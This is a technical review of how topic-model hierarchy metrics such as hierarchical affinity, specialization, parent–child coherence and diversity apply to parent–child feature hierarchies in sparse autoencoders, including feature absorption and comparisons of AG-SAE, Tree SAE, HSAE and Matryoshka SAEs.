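The columns of W are the topic directions, a lists their nonnegative strengths, σ² is the noise variance, and a larger β makes large strengths less likely. If we read the columns as decoder directions and the strengths as activations, this is the loss of an SAE that penalizes the sum of its activations. A similar derivation covers Top-K SAEs.

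The derivation assumes that the strengths of different topics are independent within a document. Girrbach and Akata note that this excludes SAEs designed to represent hierarchies, since a child that is active only when its parent is active violates the assumption. The penalty does not account for nesting either. It depends only on total strength, so "Paris" alone at strength 1 has a higher prior probability than "Paris" and "city" both at strength 1. The link is a good reason to treat features as topics, but not to expect scores for topic trees to work on features.

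A topic is a list of probabilities, so the cosine between two topics is never negative, whereas the cosine between two decoder directions can be. A decoder direction also has no word list. Girrbach and Akata had to learn one afterwards by fitting a matrix that predicts each document's words from its feature activations. Any topic metric can then be computed, but the words describe the documents in which a feature is active. If a "Paris" feature is active in travel articles, its words may include "hotel" and "museum".

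Topic models usually describe documents, while language-model SAEs usually describe tokens. Suppose every article in a collection names Paris, Rome, Lima and Oslo, and absorption stops the "city" feature from activating on "Paris" but not on the other three names. The "city" and "Paris" features are both active somewhere in every article but never on the same token, so coverage is 1 if we count articles and 0 if we count tokens. Counting articles hides the absorption, and it would also make "hotel" look like a parent of "Paris" if every article mentioned hotels.

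Topic shares add up to 1, but activations have no fixed total. If "city" is active at 3 and "Paris" at 2, normalizing them gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If an unrelated feature is also active at 5, the shares drop to 0.3 and 0.2, although neither activation has changed. Raw activations are therefore better for comparing features.

A more basic difference is what a good parent looks like. In LDA and its hierarchical versions, each word in a document comes from one topic, so a parent and child can divide the vocabulary between them. The "city" topic can contain "mayor" and "district" and leave "Paris" to its child. Liang and Deng (2025), in *A Multifacet Hierarchical Sentiment-Topic Model with Application to Multi-Brand Online Review Analysis*, build this division into their model. When a child topic generates a word, its parent also gains some weight for that word:

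```
weight = min( entropy of the children given the word / entropy of the children , 1 )
```

Entropy here measures how uncertain we are about which child topic is involved. With four equally common children, a word spread evenly over all four has a weight of 1, a word split evenly between two has 0.5, and a word found under only one has 0. If "Paris" appears under only one child, it would add nothing to the "city" topic, but a "city" feature should still be active on it.

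### Hierarchical affinity

Isonuma and colleagues evaluate their trees with two measures from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling topic hierarchies with the recursive Chinese restaurant process*. One is hierarchical affinity, which compares a parent's word distribution with those of its own children and those of other parents' children:

```
child affinity     = average cos(parent, topic) over the parent's children
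non-child affinity = average cos(parent, topic) over other parents' children
```

Child affinity should be higher than non-child affinity. Liang and Deng divide the first by the second and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of disorder. Other researchers report both numbers, and whether they are compared by ratio or by difference can change which tree looks better. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Tree-Structured Topic Modeling with Nonparametric Neural Variational Inference*, compared several models on newsgroup posts. The model of Kim and colleagues had a child affinity of 0.78 and a non-child affinity of 0.41, while Chen and colleagues' own model had 0.09 and 0.01. Kim and colleagues' model therefore has the larger difference but the smaller ratio. Chen and colleagues attribute its high values to redundancy, meaning that its parents and children repeat many of the same words.

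For features, one can replace the word distribution with a token profile, the list of a feature's activations on every token in a sample. One can also compare decoder directions. Suppose the sample contains one token each for Paris, Rome, Lima and Oslo. The parent is active at 1 on all four and the child is active at 1 on "Paris":

```
parent = (1, 1, 1, 1)
child  = (1, 0, 0, 0)
cosine = 1 / (2 · 1) = 0.5
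```

With hard absorption, the parent's profile becomes (0, 1, 1, 1) and the cosine falls to 0. The decoder cosine changes in the other direction, since the child's decoder direction takes in the parent's. With δ again for the degree of absorption:

| δ | Parent's activation on "Paris" | Cosine of token profiles | Decoder cosine | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1 |
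| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

An unrelated feature for "apple" has a cosine of 0 with "city" in every row, whether computed from token profiles or decoder directions. Token profiles therefore distinguish the true child from "apple" only before full absorption, and decoder directions do so only once absorption has begun. An "affinity" score for an SAE is thus hard to interpret unless its author says which description of the features it uses.

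If we record only whether each feature is active, the cosine of the token profiles has a simple form:

```
cosine = n_both / √(n_parent · n_child) = √(coverage · reverse coverage)
```

Cosine similarity has an advantage over coverage because, among features that fully cover the child, it ranks the narrowest highest, so "city" ranks above "place". But it also gives duplicates the top score of 1, and it is low for broad parents even when the parent–child relation is real. For example, a parent that covers 100 equally common cities cannot score above 0.1 with any single city.

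Affinity can also be high when the children have nothing in common, because a parent that is a mixture of its children resembles each of them. In the four-city example, we could replace Rome, Lima and Oslo with "cancer", "baseball" and "orbit" without changing any number. *HyHTM* (Shahid, Anand and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, a model called hARTM that had high child affinity and almost no non-child affinity but often grouped unrelated concepts. One of its families combined documents about space, medicine and baseball.

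Affinity also requires a rule for choosing the non-children. Isonuma and colleagues compare second-level parents with third-level topics, which works because their tree has fixed levels. Even WordNet has to be rearranged to have fixed levels. *TopicNet* (2021) keeps only WordNet's upper layers and attaches deeper words to an ancestor, so "dog" can become a direct child of "animal" instead of "mammal". An ordinary SAE has no levels, so its non-children have to be chosen another way. Random features would be too easy a comparison, so the non-children should fire about as often as the real children and on similar texts.

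With these changes, affinity between token profiles carries over to features if one reports coverage alongside it. Affinity between decoder directions does not carry over, because a clean hierarchy scores no better on it than unrelated features do.

### Topic specialization

The other measure from Kim and colleagues tests whether topics become more specific further down the tree. It compares a topic's word distribution with the word frequencies of the whole collection:

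```
specialization = 1 − cos(topic's word distribution, word frequencies of the corpus)
```

Chen et al. and Shahid et al. use this form, in which more specific topics have higher scores. Isonuma et al. report the cosine itself under the same name, so their scores fall as topics become more specific.

For features, the nearest version compares a feature's token profile with a profile that is 1 on every token. If we again record only whether the feature is active, this reduces to

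```
specialization = 1 − √(share of tokens on which the feature is active)
```

A "city" feature active on 1 percent of tokens scores 0.90, and a "Paris" feature active on 0.05 percent scores 0.98. The order is right, but it reflects only the features' frequencies. A dense feature active on 20 percent of tokens scores 0.55 and would look like an excellent root, whatever it represents.

Comparing words instead of tokens creates another problem. Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of a text and the vector of all word frequencies has length 0.1. A feature active only on "the" then has a specialization of 0.5. A feature for 100 city names, each making up 0.01 percent of the text, has a specialization of 0.99. The feature for "the" therefore appears far more general than the one for 100 cities. Topic researchers usually avoid this by removing very common function words before training, but language-model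 SAEs process every token.

*Unsupervised Abstractive Opinion Summarization by Generating Sentences with Tree-Structured Topic Guidance* (2021) applied affinity and specialization to sentences instead of word distributions, and changed how both were measured. It used a language model to measure similarity in meaning for affinity, and estimated how specific each sentence was on a scale from 1 to 5 for specialization. A version for features could likewise estimate how specific a feature's passages or label are, although the result would depend on the quality of that estimate.

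Even a perfect measure of specificity would not establish which parent belongs to which child. Shahid and colleagues found that topics in Griffiths and colleagues' model became more specialized with depth, but parents and children were poorly related. Chen and colleagues found the reverse problem in Isonuma and colleagues' model, where the second level was more specialized than the third. Specialization carries over to features as a check on the order of the levels, but it mostly measures frequency.

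### Parent–child coherence

Chen and colleagues introduced a measure of whether a parent and child belong together, called cross-level normalized pointwise mutual information (CLNPMI). It starts with a score for how often two words occur in the same texts:

```
NPMI(v, w) = log[ P(v, w) / (P(v)·P(w)) ] / ( −log P(v, w) )
```

P(v, w) is the share of texts that contain both words. NPMI is 1 if the words always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 if they never occur together. CLNPMI takes the top words of the parent and of the child, removes words on both lists, and averages NPMI over every pair of one remaining parent word and one remaining child word. *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses it under the name parent–child coherence (PCC).

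CLNPMI excludes words that appear on both lists because a topic and its near-copy would otherwise score highly just for being coherent. For nested features, however, this can leave nothing to measure. In the four-city example, the parent's words are Paris, Rome, Lima and Oslo, and the child's only word is Paris. Removing "Paris" leaves the child with no words, so CLNPMI is undefined. After hard absorption breaks the hierarchy, the parent's list contains only Rome, Lima and Oslo, so "Paris" stays on the child's list and CLNPMI can be computed.

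Shahid and colleagues use a related measure, hierarchical coherence, which keeps the shared words and does not normalize the mutual information. That avoids the empty list but favors duplicates. Either measure also requires counting co-occurrence in passages instead of single tokens, because a single token can't be both "Paris" and "Rome".

NPMI can also be applied to the features themselves, by counting how often both are active on the same token. The numerator is the logarithm of lift, and the denominator depends on how common the overlap is. If the parent is active on every token where the child is, the score becomes log P(parent active) / log P(child active), which falls as the parent gets broader. For a "Paris" feature active on 500 of a million tokens, such a parent scores 0.61 if it is active on 10,000 tokens and 0.39 if it is active on 50,000. Like the cosine, NPMI ranks a parent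 above a grandparent, and a duplicate above both.

CLNPMI as Chen and colleagues define it does not carry over. NPMI between activations is usable, but it adds little to coverage and lift.

### Diversity between parents, children and siblings

Good topic trees should also avoid repetition. Chen and colleagues measure the overlap rate between the N top words of a parent and the N top words of its child:

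```
overlap rate = (number of shared words) / N
```

The overlap rate is the share of the child's top words that are also among the parent's, so it is coverage measured on words instead of tokens. But Chen and colleagues treat a lower value as better. On the newsgroup posts, their own model had an overlap rate of 0.053, and they count the 0.404 of Kim and colleagues' model as a weakness. If these numbers were coverages of feature pairs, the ranking would be reversed.

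Wu and colleagues measure the same property as parent–child diversity (PCD), which they describe as the uniqueness of the top words. They do not print a formula, but a natural one is

```
diversity = 1 − 2·(shared words) / (parent's words + child's words)
```

This metric is the fraction of listed words that appear on only one of the two lists. Another common metric divides the number of distinct words by the number listed, but that ratio is always at least 0.5 for two lists of equal length. Wu and colleagues report an average as low as 0.471, which suggests they did not use it.

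In the four-city example, the lists contain five words in total, counting "Paris" twice because it is on both, so diversity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Hard absorption removes "Paris" from the parent's list, leaving three words and no overlap. Diversity then rises to 1, but only because the parent is missing a word it should have. Soft absorption leaves diversity at 0.6, because "Paris" stays on the parent's list as long as the parent is even weakly active there.

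A feature that covers 1,000 city names can fit only ten of them in a list of its ten strongest words, so it will appear diverse from nearly all its children whether or not absorption has occurred. Longer lists do not solve the problem. If we count all active tokens, a "city" feature active on 10,000 tokens and a "Paris" feature active on 500, with 480 in common, have a diversity of 0.91. An unrelated feature as rare as "Paris" would share about five tokens with "city" by chance and score 0.999. A high score then mostly indicates that the parent is broad or the pair is unrelated.

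Wu and colleagues' experiments contain examples of the latter. Their model, TraCo, uses a method to keep each child close to its own parent. When they removed it, parent–child coherence on newsgroup posts fell from 0.037 to −0.084, but parent–child diversity barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.900. They intend the two scores to be read together, and this result supports doing so. For nested features, though, using both scores is no better than using either alone, because the coherence score has no value before absorption and the diversity score improves after it.

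TraCo also trains for diversity directly. While each level of the tree learns to reconstruct the documents, the model already supplies the top 20 words of the topics on neighbouring levels, so the level improves the reconstruction more by covering other words. Removing this arrangement lowered parent–child diversity on research papers from 0.932 to 0.795. Training an SAE this way would discourage "city" from firing on the tokens where "Paris" fires, which is again absorption. Parent–child diversity should therefore not be used as a quality score for features during or after training, although a value near 0 does indicate a duplicate.

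Parent–non-child diversity (PnCD) applies the same calculation to a parent and the children of other parents. For features, a low value could indicate a missing link or a parent that is too broad. But high values are uninformative, because two random features rarely share tokens. Many of the topic models that Wu and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum. On research papers from the NeurIPS conference, TraCo scored 0.999 and another model 0.991, although their parent–child coherence was 0.077 and −0.084. The metric carries over only if one picks non-children that could plausibly overlap with the parent, such as features for rivers or companies when testing "city".

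Sibling diversity (SD), which compares the children of one parent with each other, carries over most directly. If two children of "city" are both active on "Paris" and nowhere else, the score between them is 0, which shows that they are duplicates. Parent–child coherence does not always reveal this repetition. On news articles, one of the models that Wu and colleagues compared had almost the same coherence as TraCo (−0.026 against −0.021), but its children repeated one another much more, with a sibling diversity of 0.351 against 0.946.

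Siblings can also overlap for good reasons. "Capital" and "French city" might both be children of "city" and both be active on "Paris". Token profiles are again more reliable than decoder directions for comparing siblings. If "Paris" and "Rome" have each fully absorbed "city", both decoder directions contain the city direction, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5 although the features still share no tokens. The same choice between token profiles and decoder directions applies to sibling scores designed for SAEs.

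### Relatedness without direction

The cosine between parent and child, CLNPMI, the overlap rate and the diversity score all stay the same when the parent and child are swapped. These metrics can support the claim that "city" and "Paris" are related, but they can't show which is the parent. In the clean four-city example, the cosine is 0.5 in both directions, while coverage is 1 if "city" is the parent and 0.25 if "Paris" is.

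The five invented candidates for the parent of "Paris" from the coverage test show how much this matters. "Paris" itself is active on 500 of a million tokens and has a specialization of 0.98:

| Candidate parent | Cosine of token profiles | NPMI of activations | Candidate's specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| "city" | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| second "Paris" feature | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| "hotel" | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
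| dense, unrelated | 0.01 | 0 | 0.55 |
| dense, active on nouns | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

Both measures of relatedness rank the duplicate first and "hotel" second. Specialization orders features by generality, which excludes the duplicate because it is no more general than "Paris". But "hotel" is more general than "Paris", so selecting the most closely related of the more general features would yield "hotel".

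Only coverage ranks "city" above "hotel" here, at 0.96 against 0.70. A score from topic models can help choose between candidates that pass a coverage test, such as a parent and a grandparent, but it should not replace that test.

### Agreement with human judgement

Isonuma and colleagues chose NPMI as their main score because of earlier research on how people interpret topics. According to that research, how well a topic model predicts text is a poor guide to whether people can interpret its topics, while NPMI among a topic's top words closely matches human rankings. This is good evidence for NPMI as a measure of single topics but not of trees, because a person who finds "Rome, Lima, Oslo" coherent has not judged whether that topic is the parent of "Paris".

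Chen et al. and Wu et al. extend NPMI to parent and child topics, but they show selected branches of their trees rather than asking people to judge the links. Wu et al. also test how well the topics help to classify and group documents. Topics can do well on these tests even if some of the links between them are wrong.

Simulated data let researchers compare a metric with a known tree. Liang and Deng did this for two hierarchical models in nine settings. In all nine, the model that assigned more words to the correct topic also had the higher hierarchical affinity, while the other model predicted unseen text better. Affinity was therefore a better guide than prediction to which model assigned words correctly, though a comparison of two models is limited evidence. The advantage shrank as the topics became less distinct. In one set of trees, the better model's affinity ratio fell from 3.2 to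 2.0 and then to 1.2 as Liang and Deng spread each topic over more words. Features that become less selective at a high L0 would probably have a similar effect.

The scores also vary between research groups. Chen and colleagues report a CLNPMI of 0.122 for their model on newsgroup posts and 0.113 on Wikipedia articles. Wu and colleagues tested the same model on the same two collections and report −0.089 and −0.026. Differences in vocabulary, tree size or word lists may explain the change of sign. A threshold taken from one topic-model paper would mean little in another, and even less for an SAE.

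Girrbach and Akata replace human judges with a language model, citing earlier findings that the two agree. In their intruder test, the judge sees five of a topic's top 20 words plus one word from another topic, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time. Averaged over five text collections, the judge succeeded only 54 percent of the time with 50 topics, built by merging SAE features, and 40 percent with 500 topics, though these were the best results among the models compared. The test concerns the words within a topic, so it does not validate a hierarchy.

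The intruder test could be adapted to features. A judge might receive passages for a parent, several of its claimed children and one feature from another family, and have to identify the feature that doesn't belong. Choosing an intruder that often occurs with the parent makes the test harder than choosing one at random, and closer to the mistakes that coverage allows. Judges would also need a separate question about which feature is broader, because they can find the intruder without knowing the direction of the link. People should judge at least some of the same pairs as an automated judge, since agreement between the two on word lists does not guarantee agreement on features.

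For now, the evidence from topic models justifies using these scores to find suspicious pairs, such as duplicate siblings, more than it justifies using them to confirm parents. The table gives the verdict for each metric, with the effect of hard absorption on a true parent–child pair or its siblings:

| Metric | Nearest version for features | Effect of hard absorption | Does it show direction? | Verdict |
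|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical affinity, from word distributions | Cosine of token profiles | Falls to 0 | No | Carries over with changes: report coverage too, and match non-children for frequency |
| Hierarchical affinity, from vectors | Decoder cosine | Rises, to 0.71 in the example | No | Does not carry over |
| Topic specialization | 1 − √(share of tokens active) | Parent looks slightly more specific | Only by frequency | Carries over with changes: exclude dense features |
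| Parent–child coherence (CLNPMI) | NPMI between the features' words, counted in passages | Can make an undefined score computable | No | Does not carry over |
| Parent–child diversity and overlap rate | Share of tokens on which only one feature is active | Diversity rises to 1 | No | Does not carry over, except to detect duplicates |
| Parent–non-child diversity | The same, for other parents' children | Little change | No | Carries over with changes: choose plausible non-children |
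| Sibling diversity | The same, between children of one parent | None for token profiles; decoder cosine rises to 0.5 | Not applicable | Carries over, as a check for duplicates |

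## Rival explanations and tests of whole feature hierarchies

Most tests of a parent–child link score one candidate parent at a time. They can show that "city" is a plausible parent of "Paris", but not whether another feature, or several features together, would explain "Paris" better.

### How wrong links pass pairwise tests

Suppose the "Paris" feature is active on 500 tokens and its direct parents are "city" and "French place". The other counts are invented:

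| Candidate | Tokens shared with "Paris" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "place", a grandparent | 495 | 0.99 |
| second "Paris" feature | 490 | 0.98 |
| "city" alone | 480 | 0.96 |
| "French place" alone | 470 | 0.94 |
| "city" and "French place" together | 455 | 0.91 |

The correct answer has the lowest coverage of the five candidates. Adding a second parent never raises coverage, because the tokens where both parents are active are a subset of the tokens where either one is. A grandparent is at least as broad as the parent, so it tends to have higher coverage. All five candidates pass a threshold of 0.9, and raising the threshold would eliminate the correct one first.

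Linking "Paris" to every feature that passes would also link it to the duplicate and the grandparent, while linking it only to the best one would miss both parents. To choose correctly, a test needs a quantity that improves when a missing parent is added but not when an unnecessary one is.

### Four criteria for a set of parents

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues proposed such a test as part of the Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder (AG-SAE). It treats each possible set of parents as one hypothesis. For each child, the search retrieves 24 candidate features, narrows them to 12, and considers every set of up to three, which makes 298 sets. A set has to satisfy four conditions:

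```
joint coverage = P(all parents active | child active)              at least 0.40

match          = 1 − average ‖child's contribution − sum of parents' contributions‖²
                     / average ‖child's contribution‖²             at least 0.01

added value    = (error with parents − error with parents and child)
                     / error with no features                      at least 0.0003

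margin         = match − best match of any rival set               at least 0.001
```

A feature's contribution is again its activation times its decoder direction. The match uses all tokens on which the child is active, while the added value uses only those on which all its parents are active too. The rivals are the proper subsets of the parent set, including the empty set, and all other sets of the same size.

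The added value excludes exact duplicates, since the first copy of "Paris" can't improve on a second. The margin is meant to exclude incomplete sets. For example, if "city" and "French place" each account for a different part of what "Paris" contributes, the two together match that contribution better than either does alone.

Grandparent features are harder to exclude. Suppose "Paris" has absorbed half of both the "place" direction and the "city" direction, all the parts are equally strong, and both broader features are active at half strength. The match is 0.17 for "city" alone and 0.33 for "city" and "place" together, so "place", the grandparent, is counted as a second parent. It is excluded only if adding it to "city" does not improve the match.

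Shen and colleagues also use a null model in the selection. They score random and deliberately wrong parents, and require a candidate set's match to exceed 99 percent of those scores. But if all 298 candidate sets behaved like the wrong ones, about three would still pass by chance. The margin then leaves at most one set of each size, which could be merely the least bad match if the true parents are not among the 12 candidates.

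The 32 decoys that AG-SAE rejected in the toy model were 16 incomplete sets, 12 more distant ancestors, and four features that merely occur with the child. Tree SAE rejected 28 of them, and HSAE, which links SAEs of several widths during training, rejected 25. Rejecting decoys is easy for a method that proposes few links, so the correct links are more informative. Tree SAE did poorly on these because it recovered only 10 of the 24 features.

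The toy setting was also easy in that it had 24 features in 24 dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which is closer to what researchers assume about language models. When the features varied realistically in frequency, three of the four SAE designs tested found only 7 to 9 percent of them, although they explained 71 percent of the variance. This matters for AG-SAE because one of the three was batch Top-K, the activation rule it uses, and a method can't recover the parents of features it has not found.

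### The "appellant" example

Shen and colleagues illustrate the criteria with feature 7707 in an AG-SAE for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, which is active on references to appellants, the people who appeal a court's decision. The search assigned it three parents: feature 5963, for appellate expressions; feature 14785, for forms of "appeal" and "appellant", including nonlegal uses; and feature 3242, for the parties to a lawsuit.

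In a separate sample of 4.9 million tokens, the child is active on 484. Each of the three parents is active on 93 to 98 percent of those, and all three are active on 442, a joint coverage of 0.91. The child is active on only 4.5, 11 and 38 percent of the individual parents' tokens, but on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents are active.

The match depends on all three parents. For this check, Shen and colleagues fitted a scaling factor for each parent on other data before calculating it:

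| Parents | Match on held-out tokens |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.550 |
| Without 5963 | 0.454 |
| Without 14785 | 0.441 |
| Without 3242 | 0.346 |
| Best single parent (14785) | 0.245 |
| Best rival set of three | 0.463 |

The rival set replaces feature 5963 with feature 5295. On the 442 shared tokens, adding the child reduces the reconstruction error by an amount equal to 6.2 percent of the error with no features.

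This is good evidence that the three features jointly predict the child. It is less clear that they are its parents in the sense that "city" is a parent of "Paris". An appellant is a kind of litigant, but not a kind of appeal. The child also fills almost the whole overlap between the three features, whereas "Paris" fills only a small part of the overlap between "city" and "French place", which also contains Lyon. Feature 7707 looks more like "blue square", a combination that has its own feature in a wide dictionary. Shen and colleagues chose the example for its readable legal vocabulary, so it may not be typical.

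### Why a clean pair fails the match

The match has a more general problem, which the two-concept model of absorption makes visible. On "Paris", the parent contributes (1 − δ)·f1 and the child contributes f2 + δ·f1, where δ is again the degree of absorption. The match is then

```
match = (3δ − 1)·(1 − δ) / (1 + δ²)
```

The table adds the match after rescaling, which the held-out test uses, and the probe score from Tree SAE, which compares both decoder directions with a probe for the child:

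| δ | Match | Match after rescaling | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

In an ideal pair, the parent contributes the city direction and the child contributes only what is specific to Paris. These contributions don't resemble each other, so the match is −1. The pair passes only when the child has absorbed part of the parent. After rescaling, the score keeps rising with further absorption until the parent stops activating.

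With one parent and decoder directions of length 1, the match is positive only if the cosine between the parent's and child's directions exceeds half the ratio of the parent's activation to the child's. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.04 to 0.06 between fully covered pairs. At a cosine of 0.05, a positive match would require the parent's activation to be less than a tenth of the child's. The criterion is therefore better at finding features that share content than at finding clean hierarchies.

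### The comparison on Gemma-2-2B

Shen and colleagues compared AG-SAE with four other kinds of SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For a plain SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, they added the links after training. They froze every dictionary and graph, sampled 800 links with one parent from each, and added 400 with two parents and 400 with three where a method allowed them. Each link faced three tests on new data:

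- Prediction: the parents must predict the child's contribution better than any rival set, by at least 0.001.
- Non-redundancy: adding the child must reduce the reconstruction error by at least 0.1 percent of the error with no features.
- Meaning: a language model must judge that the child's concept falls under that of its parent, or under the combined concepts of several parents.

The joint rate is the share of links that pass all three. The other test results in the table cover only links with one parent, and all figures are percentages:

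| Method | Absorption | Prediction | Non-redundancy | Meaning | Joint rate, all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 9.16 | 99.75 | 97.00 | 76.88 | 69.56 |
| HSAE | 10.24 | 92.88 | 92.13 | 56.88 | 51.13 |
| Plain SAE, links added later | 51.39 | 71.50 | 75.50 | 69.13 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents allowed | 12.71 | 60.38 | 66.25 | 30.38 | 25.44 |
| Matryoshka SAE, one parent | 12.71 | 48.25 | 54.50 | 24.25 | 22.38 |
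| Tree SAE | 5.11 | 24.63 | 24.13 | 23.25 | 18.75 |

AG-SAE performs best on every test of the links. Its lead over HSAE and Tree SAE is slightly larger than the joint rates show, because those two methods have only single-parent links. AG-SAE's joint rate on its single-parent links alone works out to about 74 percent. AG-SAE also did well on biomedical abstracts and on Qwen3.5-2B, with joint rates between 61 and 72 percent, but those experiments included no rival methods.

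AG-SAE chooses links by criteria that closely resemble the prediction and non-redundancy tests, and its training loss encourages the same properties. It leads the plain SAE by 28 points on prediction but only 8 on meaning, the one test not involved in choosing the links. With 800 links per method, an 8-point lead is more than sampling noise, but it is much smaller than the joint rates suggest.

The plain SAE might also have done better with another way of adding links. Shen and colleagues used masked cosine similarity scaled by the features' largest activations, which ranked last among the four variants Cao and colleagues compared.

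The methods also differ in how many dictionaries they use. AG-SAE, HSAE and the plain SAE each have four separate dictionaries, each of which reconstructs the whole activation vector, while the Matryoshka SAE and Tree SAE each have one shared dictionary. The methods with separate dictionaries have the three highest scores on every test of single-parent links. In AG-SAE, only 0.33 percent of the links join features from the same dictionary.

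Training pushes the directions of jointly active features apart within a dictionary, but not between dictionaries. Separate dictionaries can also contain near-copies of the same feature, which can pass all three tests. Suppose a concept makes up a tenth of the squared length of the activation vector, and two features for it have a cosine of 0.99. Adding one to the other still reduces the error by 0.2 percent, twice what the non-redundancy test requires. One also predicts the other almost perfectly, and a judge could easily accept "mentions of Paris" as a subset of "Paris and related words". Reverse coverage for all the links would show how many connect near-copies, but Shen and colleagues report it only for the appellant example.

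The best evidence for treating parents as a set comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues that used a single fixed dictionary. When they assembled sets from links chosen one at a time, 31.68 percent of the sets with several parents passed both the prediction and non-redundancy tests, compared with 64.25 percent when they chose whole sets. The dictionary can't explain this difference, but the tests still resemble the selection rule.

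### Why Tree SAE wins one comparison and loses another

Tree SAE has the lowest absorption and the lowest joint rate in the table. Shen and colleagues suggest that its absorption score benefited from its lower L0, 41 instead of about 50. But in the experiments on first letters, sparser SAEs had more absorption, so a lower L0 should have made the score worse. A low absorption score can also mean that an SAE has no proper parent feature to be absorbed, and it doesn't show whether the parent–child links are right.

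Cao and colleagues designed a test that checks whether both features are among the five closest to a probe for the child. Tree SAE ranked first in their comparison, which used GPT-2 small and did not include HSAE or AG-SAE. Shen and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model.

The two metrics can also give conflicting results for the same pair. In the two-concept model, a clean pair has a probe score of 0.71, the highest possible for directions at right angles, but fails the prediction test. Tree SAE's nested loss rewards alignment with the probe, while AG-SAE's structural loss rewards predicting the child, so each method scores better on the metric closest to its training objective.

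That can't be the whole explanation, because the language model also accepted only 23 percent of Tree SAE's links. If the three tests were independent, about 1.4 percent of the links would pass all of them, but 18.75 percent did. The same links tend to pass or fail all three tests, which suggests a common cause, possibly inactive features. Cao and colleagues list these as a weakness of the design and found that different training settings could help on Gemma-2-2B. Since Shen and colleagues trained the Tree SAE themselves, their version may perform worse than the design allows.

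A fairer comparison would swap the metrics, applying the probe test to AG-SAE's links on Gemma-2-2B and the prediction test to the original Tree SAE on GPT-2 small. If the ranking still depended on the metric, neither team's result would show which method finds better hierarchies.

### Moving absorbed content back to the parent

Once AG-SAE has a set of parents, it can use them to reduce absorption. It splits the child's decoder direction into parts that point along the parents' directions and a remainder, then moves the parents' parts back. In the two-concept model this reverses absorption exactly:

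```
before:  (1 − δ)·f1 + (f2 + δ·f1)      parent active at 1 − δ
after:   1·f1       + f2               parent active at 1
```

The reconstruction is the same, but the parent now activates at full strength on the child's tokens. In practice, training continues from this split, so the result is not exact.

Shen and colleagues used the first-letter benchmark to test one such update on a trained SAE. The absorption score fell from 42.08 to 28.11 percent, and the share of full absorption fell from 38.92 to 27.56 percent. Of the 15,306 absorption cases the benchmark had found, 82 percent received an update and 71 percent disappeared. Explained variance barely changed and L0 rose by only 0.03, so the improvement didn't come from making the SAE less sparse.

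The parents were chosen without the benchmark's letter labels, so this result is stronger evidence than the prediction test. A wrong parent would seldom be the right place to put the missing letter direction. But first letters are a small part of any hierarchy, and the result doesn't show how often the method moves content to a wrong parent elsewhere.

The repair also conflicts with the rule that finds the links. In the two-concept model, a fully repaired pair has a match of −1, so the next search would delete the link. AG-SAE's graph nevertheless stabilized, with only 3 percent of the assignments changing in the last cycle, so its features evidently still share enough content to satisfy the rule.

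### Seven requirements, tested on images

In June 2026, Grandien and colleagues proposed a broader protocol, which scores a whole hierarchy without using labels. All their data are images, so the results may not hold for language-model SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 6,100 features on vectors from the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, and on vectors from layer 26 of Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images, at the positions that hold the image. The protocol has seven requirements:

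| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Average similarity of the images on which a feature is active, weighted by activation |
| Abstractness | Share of links in which the child scores higher than the parent on the measure above |
| Sibling similarity | Average cosine between the typical images of a parent's children |
| Activation implication | Coverage |
| Activation dominance | Share of jointly active images on which the parent is at least as active as the child |
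| Frequent refinement | Share of the parent's images on which at least one child is active |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child, when any child is active |

Dominance and correlation are meant to detect soft absorption. Suppose a child's activations on four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the parent's are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Activation implication is perfect, but dominance is 0.5 and the correlation is −1, because the parent weakens as the child strengthens.

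Grandien and colleagues compared six SAE types. They included an ordinary Top-K SAE, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of features. The others were a matching-pursuit SAE and H-SAE, the design of Muchane and colleagues in which each broad feature has its own small set of narrow ones. (HSAE, without the hyphen, is a different method.) Most of the hierarchies were shallow. These are averages over three training runs on CLIP:

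| SAE type | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | none | – | – |

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity has to reconstruct each vector from its 64 most active features, then from its 128 most active, and so on. It was the only SAE type with many features below the second level. But about 1,700 of its features were active on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, so some of the deeper features are probably near-copies. Sibling similarity can't detect these because copies score highest on it.

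The ordinary Top-K SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity but poorly on dominance, refinement and correlation. Both Matryoshka types generally improved the activation scores, but the one with nested widths scored close to random on interpretability and abstractness. The trends were similar for all three models, so the SAEs are a more likely cause than the vectors they were trained on.

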